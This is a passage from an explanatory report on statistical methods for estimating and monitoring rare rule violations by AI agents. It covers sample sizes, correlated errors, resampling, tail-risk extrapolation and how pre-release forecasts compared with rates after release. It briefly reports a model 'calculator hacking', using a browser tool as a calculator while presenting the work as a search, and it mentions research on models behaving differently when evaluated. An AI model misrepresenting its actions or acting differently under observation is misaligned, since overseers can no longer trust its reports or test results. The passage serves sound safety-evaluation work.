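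The operator needs to find about 8a² errors to estimate the violation rate to within a factor of two. The relative uncertainty in a count of x errors is about 1/√x, and converting the error rate to a violation rate multiplies that uncertainty by a. If a violation takes three errors in a row (a = 3), the operator needs 72 errors, or about 7,200 actions at a per-action error rate of p = 0.01.

The alternative is to count violations directly. By the rule of three, claiming fewer than one violation per million actions requires about three million actions without one. An agent that takes 200 actions an hour would need 20 months to reach that number. A fleet of 1,000 would need only 15 hours, but if the agents shared a cause of failure that didn't occur that day, the logs would provide little evidence about how often it occurs.

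So the conversion needs about 400 times fewer actions than direct counting, because it assumes that errors are independent. The same 7,200 actions can test that assumption. If errors are independent, the log should contain about 0.7 pairs of consecutive errors. If an error is followed by another 30 percent of the time, it should contain about 22 pairs, and probably a few violations as well. An operator who finds 20 pairs can reject the claim of one violation per million actions. Finding none is good evidence against strong clustering, but only in the conditions that the log covers.

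### Windows that overlap and actions that depend on each other

Counting windows instead of actions can greatly overstate the evidence in a log. A log of 3,000 actions contains 2,951 windows of 50 actions, but neighbouring windows share 49 actions, and only 60 windows fit without overlapping. If no window contains a violation, the rule of three therefore gives an upper limit of about 3/60, or 5 percent of windows. Treating all 2,951 windows as independent would wrongly lower that limit to about one in 1,000. Applying the rule to violations per action avoids the problem, because it gives at most one violation in 1,000 actions however many windows the operator counts.

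Actions in the same run also carry less information than actions from separate runs. The usual correction divides the number of actions by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is now the number of actions per run and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to test prompts written from shared templates. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 3,000 actions count as about 880, and the limit on p after a clean log rises from 0.001 to 0.0034.

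With this correction, the operator would need 10,200 clean actions to get back to 0.001. The paper describes the correction as only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each run draws its own error rate from a beta distribution. Under that model, the operator would need about 6,100 clean actions to make the same claim, so the simple correction is too cautious here, though 3,000 actions are too few by either method.

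When the log does contain errors or violations, resampling can show how uncertain their rate is. The operator draws whole runs at random from the log, with replacement, until the sample has as many runs as the log, then computes the sample's violation rate. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of these rates form the interval. Drawing whole runs keeps each burst of errors intact. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which evaluates ways of detecting when agents go wrong, and TraceToChain both resample whole runs for this reason. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), resampling groups of related conversations gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide as treating each conversation as independent did.

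If several runs attempt the same task, the operator should resample tasks instead of individual runs, since runs of the same task share its difficulty. A single continuous log isn't divided into runs, so the operator has to cut it into blocks much longer than both the window and a typical burst of errors, then resample the blocks. It is best to find the violations before cutting, because joining random blocks can create violations that never happened.

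Resampling works poorly for rare events. If a log contains no violations, every resampled log also contains none, so the confidence interval goes from zero to zero. The operator then has to go back to the rule of three and apply it to runs. After 300 independent runs without a violation, the operator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of runs contain one.

It also works poorly with few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that such intervals are too narrow when a test draws on only a few sources, and suggests using earlier results to estimate the variation between sources. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 test items. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.025 for a difference in harmful answers, but resampling gave 0.18 because a few of the resampled data sets contained almost no variation in this rare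 behaviour. An operator with a million actions from only 20 customers has the same problem.

### Extrapolating from small tests

If the operator cannot test three million actions, they might try to extrapolate from a smaller test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) develops a method of extrapolation for single queries to a model. The method estimates each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be small but measurable even if an ordinary test, with one reply per query, would find no unwanted behaviour.

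The method uses the ten largest probabilities in the test. It converts each probability P to a score, −ln(−ln P), and fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such queries are. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

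Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of its worst-query forecasts for misuse, while a simpler method based on a log-normal curve did so in 72 percent.

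The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten worst test queries show the shape of the tail. A kind of query that never appears in the test can break both assumptions. The largest deployment in the experiments was about 1,000 times the size of the test, so the experiments leave forecasts for larger ratios untested. An operator could in principle apply the method to agents by replacing queries with tasks, but would have to run each task many times to estimate its chance of a violation. The experiments don't show that the straight line would hold for long runs.

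Other researchers avoid extrapolation by testing failure-prone inputs more often than they normally occur and correcting for it afterwards. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that measuring an error rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 percent takes ten million ordinary samples. In tests on school maths problems with variable names and numbers, failures were concentrated on a few values. In one problem, 82 percent of an OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers' program learns which values cause trouble, tests those more often, and weights each result by its normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test. This reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 156. The correction depends on knowing exactly how often each value should occur, and an operator rarely knows this about customers' requests.

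*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar correction but changes the model instead of the queries. It samples replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9 by breaking the rare event into a series of less rare ones and multiplying their conditional probabilities.

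Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use the same idea to estimate, from as few as 200 evaluations, how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

Breaking the event into stages suits window constraints because a violation already consists of several errors. An operator could save the agent's state, including its files and databases, after each error in the log and restart the agent many times from there. With 72 errors and 20 restarts from each, the operator would see 1,440 actions that follow an error, compared with 72 in the original log. The 20 restarts from one error are not independent, so these actions would provide less information than 1,440 independent ones.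 They would still provide much more information than the original log about how often a second error follows, and the operator could repeat the process from the second errors to learn how often a third follows.

### Changes after testing

All of these methods describe the agent and the work that the operator tested. Williams and colleagues provide rare evidence on whether such estimates remain accurate after release. They had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, and measured how often it misbehaved. After release, they measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

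The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the real product, rather than from a change in users. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

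If a forecast of p is off by a factor of two to five, an operator who uses it to calculate the rate of three independent errors in a row will be off by a factor of 8 to 125. The forecasts also cover only one reply at a time, so they can't show whether errors will cluster. Agents are harder to test because the test also has to imitate files, networks and other tools. Williams and colleagues gave a language model access to the original code and past tool results and had it imitate the tools for coding agents. Another model could then no longer tell the imitation from the real tools, but this doesn't yet show that the imitation predicts violation rates.

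The mix of tasks can change even if the model doesn't. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this. An operator who keeps a separate violation rate for each type of task can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes, but not if the new mix includes a type of task that isn't in the log. If a new type makes up 1 percent of the actions and has 100 times the usual violation rate, it roughly doubles the overall rate.

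Users change too. Jones and colleagues point out that people who try to misuse a model can adapt to it, and that others will find new uses as models improve. The clearest case is a change of model, because three million actions without a violation by the old version don't test the new one. They may still provide a reasonable starting guess for the new version's violation rate, as the comparison with GPT-5.4's predecessor suggests, but the operator has to restart the count to support its claim.

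After release, violations are too rare to give an early warning. At 4,800 actions a day, an agent with one violation per million actions has one about every seven months. If the rate rises tenfold, the next violation still takes three weeks on average. If the cause is a higher error rate, counting errors reveals it much sooner. When a violation requires three independent errors in a row, its rate rises tenfold if the per-action error rate p rises from 1 to about 2.2 percent, which increases the daily number of errors from 48 to 103.

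A change in clustering would not affect the error count. If 30 percent of errors began to be followed immediately by another error while p stayed at 1 percent, the agent would still make 48 errors a day but commit about three violations a day. Pairs of consecutive errors would rise from one every two days to about 14 a day, so an operator who also counts pairs would notice the change on the first day.
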